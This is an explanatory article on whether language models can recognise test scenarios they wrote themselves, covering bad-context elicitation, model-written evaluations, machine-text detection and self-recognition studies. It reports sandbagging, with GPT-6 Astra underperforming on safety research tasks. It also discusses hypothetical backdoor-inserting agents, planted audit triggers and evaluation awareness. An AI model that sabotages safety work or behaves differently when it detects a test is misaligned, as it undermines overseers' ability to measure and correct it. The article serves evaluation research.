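# Can Language Models Recognise Test Inputs They Wrote Themselves?

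## Test inputs written by the model under test

Developers test large language models before release by placing them in situations where they might do harm. Experts need a long time to write such situations by hand, so developers increasingly have language models write them, and sometimes the same model writes and takes the test. The results are informative only if the model behaves in the invented situation as it would in a real one, and it might behave differently if it can tell the two apart.

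Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, cleanly fixes a bug in a payment library when a user asks (task A). Working on the same bug for one particular customer, the agent would also insert a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker (situation B). Nobody has seen B yet. A researcher shows the agent A and asks it to write out B in full, with the instructions, the files and the customer's message. If the agent complies, the researcher can run it on B and study the backdoor before it reaches any customer.

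A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, user messages, files, tool outputs and earlier turns. A bad context, B, is one in which a model that normally behaves well would misbehave. B is self-written if the model under test wrote it. B should resemble deployment, which is the model's real use.

Something like the step from A to B has already happened in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI described an experiment that gave its GPT-6 Astra model paired coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, and only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version read as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about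 16% in the other, and explicit refusals accounted for little of the gap. OpenAI's staff had first encountered the behaviour in their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes one project that made no progress for days with Astra and then went quickly with another model.

### Eliciting bad contexts

Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak named the general problem "eliciting bad contexts" in January 2025. An agent behaves innocuously in context A but in some sense knows of a related context B where it would not, and the problem is to find a method that turns A into B. This sounds almost easy, because it only requires a string that makes the same model produce a bad result, and by assumption an honest model could supply one.

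In its *Interpretability* agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks whether a model contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it might act maliciously. UK AISI hopes to produce a dataset so similar to deployment that good behaviour learned on it carries over. Its alignment team also has a practical reason to treat this as a separate subproblem. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of models, get a goal far less ambitious than decoding a whole network, and people who work on supervising models can assume a solution and continue with their own part.

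Checking a candidate string B is easier than finding one. The researcher runs B through the model and reads the output, without having to trust the model's account of itself or understand its internals. If the model inserts the backdoor, B is a bad context. If it doesn't, either B was harmless or the model took it for a test, and the researcher can't tell which from the output alone.

Jailbreaks complicate the definition. A jailbreak is an input crafted to get around a model's training, and with enough optimisation an attacker can make a model say almost anything. Inputs that elicit bad behaviour therefore nearly always exist, and producing one shows little about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Irving and colleagues held that there is still a sensible notion of a bad context that is not a jailbreak, but they found it hard to define. Counting only sustained harmful courses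 of action, rather than a single bad word, doesn't fully solve the problem, because a strong jailbreak can cause those too. It seems necessary to also restrict the inputs to those that could plausibly arise without an adversary.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) pairs ordinary instructions for agents that operate a computer with slightly altered versions. The original instructions cause no trouble, but the altered ones bring out harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Its analysis is meant to find patterns such as urgent wording ("ASAP"), which a user in a hurry might write without intending an attack.

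A model might also know that a bad context exists without being able to write one, just as mathematicians can prove a large number composite without finding any of its factors. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) includes a small version of asking a model to write such a context. Researchers trained an invented word to make a model give wrong answers, then asked the model to describe its coming response in words that would cause the same behaviour if used as an instruction. A one-sentence instruction is much less to write than a repository with a history and a plausible customer. Irving and colleagues thought the gap between knowing and writing was a minor part of the difficulty, and argued that solving only the cases where it causes no problem would still remove much of the risk.

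That may overestimate how well models know themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve model configurations how often they would, for instance, abandon a correct answer under pushback or lie under pressure, and compared the replies with measured rates across nine evaluations. The match was scored by correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour scored +0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised that to +0.24, but asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at +0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at +0.35. The models seem to have relied mostly on general expectations about AI assistants, with a flattering bias when the question was about "you". Finetuning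 a model on its own record helped narrowly, and changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. The study asked for rates, not whole contexts, so a model might still be able to write B without being able to say how often B would work. But the results give little reason to expect that a model asked for its own worst situations will describe anything more specific to itself than the situations in which AI systems in general go wrong.

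### How a model writes and scores text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before, and then draws one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. The probability of a whole page is extremely small, so researchers work with logarithms and usually average them per token. The negative of this average is the cross-entropy, which is about 1.5 here in natural logarithms. Low cross-entropy means the text is predictable to the model.

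Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which a model draws each token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers train it further to act as an assistant, which produces a chat model. Because this training changes the probability of each next token, a base model and the chat model built on it can write quite different versions of the same customer's email.

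### From a request to a dataset

Model-written tests predate the current concern about them. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large sets of questions about a model's behaviour, used another model to discard the poor ones, and gave the rest to the models they were studying. Those were mostly short questions with fixed answers. Current tools write whole situations, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow.

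A researcher first describes the behaviour of interest, such as a tendency to resist shutdown, and may attach a few example transcripts. A model expands this into an account of how the behaviour might appear and why it matters. It then generates scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt (the standing instructions for the model under test) and an environment. One model then simulates the user and the output of any tools, while the model under test responds, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

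Then a judge, a language model that classifies or compares texts, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. In Bloom, a score of 7 or more counts as a hit. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand to check how reliable such scores are. Their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The judge can also score how unrealistic a scenario is or whether the model under test says it is being evaluated, and researchers can drop the transcripts that do worst on these measures.

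Developers can use what remains to measure the share of hits across the suite. They can also collect the contexts in which the model misbehaved, pair them with better responses and train on the pairs. When the model wrote those contexts itself, the collection is called a self-elicited dataset.

Routine evaluations already test models on inputs they wrote themselves. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios for Bloom's study of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally, and was also one of the four models tested. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that measured rates depend heavily on which model builds the test for which target.

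### Searching for a context instead of asking for one

A researcher who doubts the model's candour or self-knowledge can find test inputs without asking the model for them. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing passage and uses an optimiser to alter it until the model's activations or output change. Of its 715 tasks, 205 involve activating a chosen feature inside a model as strongly as possible, 500 involve rewriting one sentence of a short story to change the model's next word, and 10 involve models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour.

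The method they build on, evolutionary prompt optimisation, needs access to the model's internals. It computes gradients, which estimate how much each possible token swap would help, tries the promising swaps and keeps the best. In effect it looks for a text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where $f$ measures the effect the researcher is after, $p_i$ is the probability a language model gives to token $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. Without the second term the search tends to return gibberish. Even with it the results are uneven. In a story about a hike, the search replaced a sentence about packing extra water with "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which makes "injured" a likelier ending than "triumphant". In a story where a health plan should come out as "rash", it produced nonsense about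 shingles and fever, having found the medical meaning of the word.

The search mostly failed on the planted triggers, which come closest to the original problem. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered one of two or three tokens. A search that changes one token at a time gets no sign of progress until the whole password is in place. The search also failed to find the trigger in another model, which had learned to give wrong answers on purpose whenever a system log suggested an audit. When Graham and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on known examples of the trigger and then optimised towards it, they drew out the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. However, this method required examples of the trigger that a researcher would be trying to discover.

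Optimised contexts may not avoid the recognition problem, because the fluency term rewards text to which a language model assigns high probability, and a model's own writing contains a lot of such text.

### What recognition would require

A self-elicited dataset can mislead in the way researchers fear only if four conditions hold: text that a model generates carries marks of its origin, the model under test detects those marks, it then infers that it is in a test, and this inference changes its behaviour. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

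The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable a text is under the model than under human writers, and any regularity that raises it is a fingerprint. If a base model matched human writing perfectly and sampled at temperature 1, the ratio would be the same for every text and there would be no fingerprints to find. No actual model matches human writing that closely, but a context assembled mostly from real files and emails may contain very little generated text.

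A model may also not use a fingerprint that is present in the text. Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separate classifier could score 0.99 on texts even if their authorship has no influence on the model that reads them. Blandfort and Pawar, summarising earlier work, describe attribution by outside classifiers as highly accurate and self-recognition by models as contested.

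If a model recognises machine-written text, how strongly this suggests a test depends on how much of that text the model meets in deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 context in 100 is a test and that 90% of tests contain generated text. If 30% of real contexts also contain it, noticing it raises the probability of a test from 1% to about 3%. If only 1% of real contexts contain it, the probability rises to about 48%. Coding agents spend much of their time in files that models wrote, so for them the inference may be weak. A complaint that is supposedly from a customer but is written in the model's own style would be stronger evidence of a test.

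Whether a model that recognises a test changes its behaviour depends on why it misbehaves. An agent that inserts backdoors when it expects to get away with them has good reason to hold back in a test. Astra looks different, because OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities or trying to influence decisions about its deployment, and considers excessive caution the most likely explanation. Excessive caution would give the model no obvious reason to work harder under observation. Signs of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell evaluations from deployment, are increasing. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. But a model can notice a test and still behave as before.

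A difference in behaviour between self-written and real contexts is not enough to establish the chain either. The agent may behave well without recognising anything, because the self-written B is a weaker temptation, with a less convincing customer or a backdoor that would be pointless to insert.

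## How machine-written text differs from human text

A machine-written customer email may contain no odd sentences and still differ measurably from one written by a person. In that case, the difference is made up of many slight preferences for one word over another. Each preference is too small to notice, but the log-likelihood ratio adds them up.

### Adding up small differences

Take a text $x$ of $n$ tokens and two possible sources, a model $M$ and human writers $H$. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

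$$\Lambda(x)=\log\frac{p_M(x)}{p_H(x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_M(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{p_H(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

With natural logarithms, the total is measured in nats. A total of $\Lambda$ nats multiplies the odds that the model, rather than a person, wrote the text by $e^{\Lambda}$, so a positive total raises those odds and a negative one lowers them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each token of the model's text is on average 0.05 nats more probable under the model than under human writers, a difference of about 5%. If the tokens count as independent evidence, 20 of them add up to 1 nat, which favours the model as the author by about 2.7 to 1. After 100 tokens, a short paragraph, the total is 5 nats, or 148 to 1. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 100 that the model wrote the text would now put them at about 3 to 2.

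Individual texts vary around these averages. If the total follows a normal distribution, its variance is twice its mean, and a 20-token text by the model would look more human than machine-written about 24% of the time. This falls to 6% at 100 tokens and to less than 0.1% at 400. Real text fits these estimates less closely, because patterns typical of a model may be strong in one sentence and almost absent from the next ten. Nobody knows $p_H$ exactly, so every practical detector has to approximate the ratio or use a substitute.

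### Why a perfect base model would leave no marks

Training lowers a base model's loss, which is its average cross-entropy on the training text. We assume for now that people wrote all of that text. If the model matched the text's distribution perfectly, every term in the sum would be $\log 1 = 0$, and no reader, including the model, could do better than guessing where a sample came from.

Real models fall short of this, but part of the argument still applies to them. Suppose a test flags 60% of a model's continuations of human passages and only 50% of the continuations that people wrote. The difference, 0.1, is the test's advantage. Anyone with the test can improve the model by making the flagged continuations slightly less probable and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The corrected model writes more like people, so it predicts their text better and its loss falls. Any test that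 works therefore shows that the loss could be lower, and no test can work on a model whose loss can't be lowered in this way.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, turned this idea into a theorem. If a test looks at $k$ tokens at a time and has advantage $a$, the correction multiplies the probability of flagged stretches by $e^{-a}$ before rescaling, and lowers the loss per token by at least

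$$\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

The training procedure finds the lowest loss for a model of one size and then for a slightly larger one, without needing the test. If the larger model does hardly any better, there was no useful correction left to add to the smaller one, so no test below a certain size can distinguish the smaller model's text from the training text by more than a chosen margin.

The theorem's guarantee is weak for actual models. It covers recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current models, and assumes that training reaches the lowest loss. It also requires the model to be much larger than the test. For stretches of 100 tokens and a margin of 0.1, the model may have to be about a hundred million times larger, ignoring constants. A model that inspects its own writing is a test as large as the model, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it can tell that writing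 from human text.

The incentive to remove a mark is weak too. With the same numbers, the guaranteed improvement is 0.000025 nats per token, which real training could easily miss. Cao and Vempala also derive how close a model must come to human text before tests fail. A test's advantage on $k$ tokens is at most $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the average gap per token between the model's predictions and the human distribution. This bound guarantees that no test on 100 tokens has an advantage above 0.1 only if the gap is at most 0.0002 nats, 250 times smaller than the 0.05 in the illustration.

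Some signs of machine-written text are easy to check but hard for a model to avoid. A model that continues "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" will probably write wrong numbers, which a reader can detect by multiplying them. The theorem still holds in such cases because it allows the model a running time that grows enormously with the length of the stretch of text. A generated repository could have the same weakness, such as a checksum that doesn't match the file beside it, even if its comments read naturally.

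Text from base models looks fairly human to at least some detectors. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found this when it tested commercial detectors on text that unmodified base models wrote as continuations of human passages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written beginnings. Detectors flagged the post-trained text more often, and that text shared less of its wording with a large reference corpus.

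*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) provides contrary evidence. It applied DivEye, a detector that measures how predictability varies across a text, to eight versions of the model OLMo-3-7B. The base version was the hardest to detect, but DivEye still reached 97.33% accuracy on it, compared with 100% on some of the post-trained versions. OLMo-3-7B is a small model, so its writing may be further from human writing. The experiment also mixed temperatures and used top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens at each step and would make even a perfect base model write too few rare words. A base model's samples may therefore pass as human, depending on the model, the sampling and the detector.

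### How post-training narrows the range of outputs

In post-training, developers train the base model on examples of good answers and then often apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of responses that people rate highly. Nothing in this process rewards the model for using each phrase as often as people do. If raters slightly prefer answers that open with a courtesy, the model can raise its score by opening with one almost every time, although most human writers do so only occasionally.

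Entropy, $-\sum p\log p$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token. Raising $e$ to the average entropy gives the branching factor, the effective number of choices at each step. The branching factor is 12 when 12 tokens are equally probable, and about 1.2 when one token has a probability of 95% and another has 5%. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that post-training typically divides the branching factor by 2 to 5 over a whole output, and that it can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the beginning. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) measured a drop in mean entropy from 1.48 for a base model to 0.96 for its post-trained version.

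This kind of narrowing produces much stronger evidence than the 0.05 nats per token in the illustration. If people choose among 12 equally probable opening words and the model picks one of them 95% of the time, that word contributes $\log(0.95 \times 12)$, about 2.4 nats, as much as nearly 50 tokens at 0.05 nats each. An opening that the model almost never uses is likewise strong evidence that a person wrote the text.

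*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) found that detectors tended to do better on a model's answers to general instructions after fine-tuning and RLHF. It attributes this to lower diversity, and suggests that the model may also have seen a good deal of machine-written text during those stages. The effect should be smaller for text such as configuration files and error logs, which leave people and models about equally little freedom in what to write. Much of what a coding agent reads is of this kind.

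### Detectors built on probabilities

The simplest detectors compute a text's average log probability per token under a model and flag the text if it is high. This runs into trouble with plain human prose on a familiar subject, which is also predictable. *DetectGPT* (2023) instead compared each passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model rewrites small parts of the passage, the suspected source model scores all the versions, and the detector computes

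$$\log p(x) - \text{average of }\log p(\tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ stands for the rewrites. A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of its probability, so almost any change makes it less probable and the difference is positive. For human text the difference is close to zero. On generated news articles this raised AUROC by more than 0.1 over the best earlier method of its kind for several source models. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) later made the comparison token by token and so avoided scoring many rewrites.

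DetectGPT works best with access to the model that wrote the text. A model reading its own writing has that access in a sense, since it computes the probabilities DetectGPT relies on, though it may not use them. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) removed the need for the source model by comparing the scores of two closely related models. The paper speculates that this works because modern language models have nearly the same components and were trained on much of the same web text, which makes them similar to one another. If so, machine-written text has features common to many models, and a reader can detect them without knowing which model wrote it. The paper did not cover source code.

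### Classifiers that name the model

Models also write differently from one another. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts, collected 11,000 texts from each, and trained a classifier on 10,000 texts per model to identify which model wrote each text. On the remaining texts, the classifier told ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. For four smaller post-trained models, accuracy was 96.3%.

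The classifier was only 87.3% accurate on the base versions of those four models, as expected if post-training adds much of what makes each model's text distinctive. That is still far above the 25% from guessing, and the classifier could tell any two of the base models apart at least 81.7% of the time. At most one of the four can therefore match any single standard of human writing exactly. They probably come close to different standards, because each developer assembles its own training text and there is no single distribution of human writing.

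Much of the signal is in the choice of words, since shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy. For post-trained models, the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, consistent with the finding that post-training reduces variety most at the beginning of an output. Accuracy for the four smaller models fell only to 93.0% when they were told to answer in one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when told to answer in plain text. It also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the responses, so part of the signal is in their content.

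Raising the temperature also does little to disguise machine-written text. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures had produced a post-trained model's text, and its accuracy was only 37.9%, against 20% by chance. That model's word choices were presumably already narrow, so temperature had less to change than in a base model.

Text from closely related models is harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished the text of one Qwen model's base version from that of its post-trained version with 96.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 59.8% for four sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5. All these classifiers also had thousands of labelled examples and a short list of candidates, which a model under test lacks.

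### One text and one prompt

Language models used to do poorly when researchers simply asked them whether a machine had written a text, but this has changed quickly. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text* what current models can do with one text and one prompt, without tools, examples or a list of possible authors.

Following the prompt, each model judges separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas, meaning the claims, the events and their organisation. For each judgment, it lists evidence with quotations, weighs it, and estimates AI's share from 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 or more counts as AI. Ten models judged all 36,427 documents, which came from 24 public datasets of news, fiction, student essays, peer reviews and other prose. People had written 11,689 of the documents unaided, and models had written 16,149. Most of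 the rest were human texts that a model had rewritten or polished.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the purpose. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people (0.01%), and Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 0.1%. Carbon caught only 81% of the texts that a person wrote and a model edited. Some of those edits were extremely light, since one dataset counts a text as machine prose if a model changed about 2% of its words.

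Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents and measured how often each model correctly judged whether both the prose and the ideas came from a human or a machine, giving equal weight to each of the four combinations. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, barely above the 25% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 59%. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 91%, with 94% on prose and 97% on ideas. Across models, the score had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. Older findings that models can't detect machine text are therefore weak evidence about the models that developers now test.

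Most of the datasets were public, so the models might have seen some of the documents in training. A check on 1,000 news articles published after every tested model was released suggests that this explains little of their performance. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these articles. They flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human-written, a higher rate than on the older texts, though Pangram may have misclassified some of these. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more of the leading models' verdicts than running the same prompt twice.

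The full prompt helps less with judging prose than with judging ideas. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol a bare question about some 5,500 documents, it was right about the prose 88.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% with the full prompt. For ideas, the full prompt raised accuracy from 85.0% to 97.0%. A model under test is not asked such a question and may never consider who wrote its context, but if it does consider the wording, it needs little guidance to judge it.

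Even if people reword a scenario that a model invented, a model may still recognise the idea as machine-made. The corpus contains 50 short stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. The sample is small, and fiction may reveal more about its inventor than a bug report would. The models tended to cite explicitly stated themes and morals as signs of machine ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ones. In the prose itself, they treated hedged assertions as a sign of AI.

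### Naming the laboratory but not the model

In a second experiment, Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 laboratories write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then named the author of each text without a list of candidates. The prompt stated that a language model had written the text, so the experiment tested only whether they could identify which one.

| Model naming the author | Right laboratory: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Right laboratory: the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
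|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first column somewhat overstates the models' ability, because they named the largest laboratories too often. When Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" it was right only 51% of the time, and when it answered "OpenAI" only 39%. Many of the errors were on texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of these texts to Claude, although Fable 5.2 had recognised Moonshot in 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5. One likely cause is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model, and it picks up that model's style as well as its skills. Anthropic has reported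 distillation campaigns against Claude by both companies.

When models correctly named the laboratory behind a text, their explanations described a distinct style for each one. GPT hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence where other models invent specifics, and often uses aphorisms. Its stories have clipped dialogue and one-line paragraphs, and its news articles leave out the comma before the last item of a list. Claude treats opposing views charitably and has a dry wit. Its stories repeat motifs and end quietly, and it puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini piles up adjectives, intensifiers and stock phrases, gives invented people common default names, and mixes curly and straight quotation marks. These cues may not be what decided the models' answers. Still, the explanations also noted Claude's dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and far less often in texts by earlier models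 from those two laboratories.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could almost never name the exact model that wrote a text if that model was recent. Fable 5.2 named the right model for one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026, and Opus 5.5 for none. They usually named an older model from the same laboratory. For the three models that came out before mid-2025, Fable 5.2 was right 64% of the time and Opus 5.5 about half the time. The most likely reason is that they were trained on more of the older models' writing, since the web has many labelled samples of it and few or none of a new model's.

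A model under test is usually among the newest, so its training data can include plenty of text by its predecessors but hardly any that the web attributes to the model itself. It also seems to gain no special advantage from being the author. Opus 5.5 named Anthropic for 83.8% of the texts it had written, while Fable 5.2 and Argon did so for 97.3% and 95.9% of the same texts. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon were all slightly less accurate on texts from their own laboratory than on those from the other two large laboratories. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on OpenAI's texts, but it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything. Experiments that ask a model directly whether it wrote a text can test more closely for such an advantage.

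A coding agent that reads a customer complaint it wrote itself may therefore conclude that a language model wrote it, perhaps one from the agent's own laboratory, without recognising the complaint as its own. Concluding that a model wrote the complaint may be enough to make the agent suspect a test, since the complaint is supposed to come from a person.

The argument about perfect base models covers only a base model's own samples, and chat models write most test contexts, so it gives little reason to think models will fail to recognise them. Training may even teach models to recognise text written by chat models. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31.1% of the tokens in good-quality web text from August 2026 are AI-generated. A base model trained on this mixture can predict the next word better if it identifies early whether a person or a chat model is writing, because a chat model's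 word choices are much narrower. But if real contexts contain a similar share of machine-written text, its presence alone is weak evidence of a test.

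## Whether a model recognises its own writing when asked

To test self-recognition, researchers give the same request to several authors, then show some of the results to one of the models in a new conversation and ask which ones it wrote. The model has no memory of the earlier conversation, so it can rely only on the text. Published scores for models not trained for this task range from less than 30% to about 95%, and much of the variation comes from how researchers ask the question.

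### Pairs, single texts and lists

In a pairwise test, the model sees two texts and chooses the one it wrote. In an individual test, it sees one text and says whether it wrote it. In a naming test, it picks the author from a list. The individual test most closely resembles the situation of a model under test, which reads one customer complaint and has no second version to compare it with.

Yes-or-no answers are also the easiest to misread. Suppose a model sees 300 texts and wrote 100 of them. If it always answers "no", it is right about the 200 texts by others, so its raw accuracy is 66.7%. A second model answers "yes" to 60 of its own 100 texts and to 60 of the other 200. It is right 60 + 140 = 200 times and also scores 66.7%, but only the second model can tell the texts apart at all. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on a model's own texts and the accuracy on everyone else's,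 is 50% for the first model and 65% for the second.

Showing the model a pair of texts avoids this problem because it has to choose one, but its choice may depend on which text comes first. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) swapped the order of the two texts and found that GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Researchers therefore usually show each pair in both orders. Removing every other difference between the texts, such as length or quality, is harder, and a model could use any that remain to choose without recognising its own writing.

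### Early success with summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that also included a human-written summary of each article. When shown one of its own summaries alongside one by another model or a person, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time. All three models did better than chance overall and were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of either GPT model.

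Scores fell when the models saw one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 could still recognise its own summaries to any real degree. Even GPT-4 very rarely answered "yes" when asked whether it had written a summary, including when it had. Panickssery and colleagues could detect its ability only because they recorded the probability it gave to "yes" instead of just counting its answers.

They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on labelled pairs from 500 articles. Both models exceeded 90% accuracy on pairs from other articles, and training on one collection carried over to the other. The summaries therefore contained enough information to identify their author, but models without this training had failed to use most of it.

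### Choosing the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks ask, and told each of ten models to write 500 questions whose answers would help it recognise itself. Many of the questions had no correct answer. One asked for any person, object or concept and three unique attributes of it, which might work if a model could recognise the choices it tends to make. All ten models answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or a company, and each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

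When Davidson and colleagues asked models which answer they had written, the models seem to have picked the one they rated best. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The models largely agreed on whose answers to choose, and the resulting ranking resembled a public leaderboard, except for GPT-4. The overall pattern stayed the same when the models were asked which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written.

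The models also did no better on questions they had written themselves, which fits the poor self-knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar measured. On a few questions, some models were more than 90% accurate, often because the model had opened its answer with a stock preamble, refused to answer or used unusual formatting. A model that saw many such answers in one context might combine them into a fairly reliable guess.

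In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had models judge each text on its own, without another to compare it with. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model judged whether it had written each text. Since a model had written only one text in ten, it could score 90% by always answering "no", and no model did better. The average score was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, where Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to answering mostly "yes".

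When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although those models had written only 40% of them. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. Four of the models produced written reasoning, which often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and associated good writing with them.

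Some of the errors had little to do with style. GPT-5 sometimes took "gpt-5" for an invented name because its training data predated its release. When Bai and colleagues asked GLM-4.5 who it was, it said it was Claude in half of the trials. GPT-5 also attributed one of Gemini's texts to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model. Newer models still tend to choose famous names. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed 88% and 93% of Kimi K2's texts to Claude, although they found far fewer of Claude's traits in those texts than in Kimi K3's.

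### Longer code looks like one's own

Code makes a cleaner test than prose because researchers can change its style without changing what it does. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five models solve short Python problems from three benchmarks. Each model was then shown one solution at a time and asked whether it had written it. A third of the solutions were its own. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every benchmark. Raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, mostly because some models answered "yes" far more often than others. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did so for 58% to 97% of the solutions, depending on the benchmark and the solution's author.

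On pairs the scores varied much more. A selection shows what they depended on:

| Model asked | Author of the other solution | Own solution was longer | Chose its own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% |
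| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

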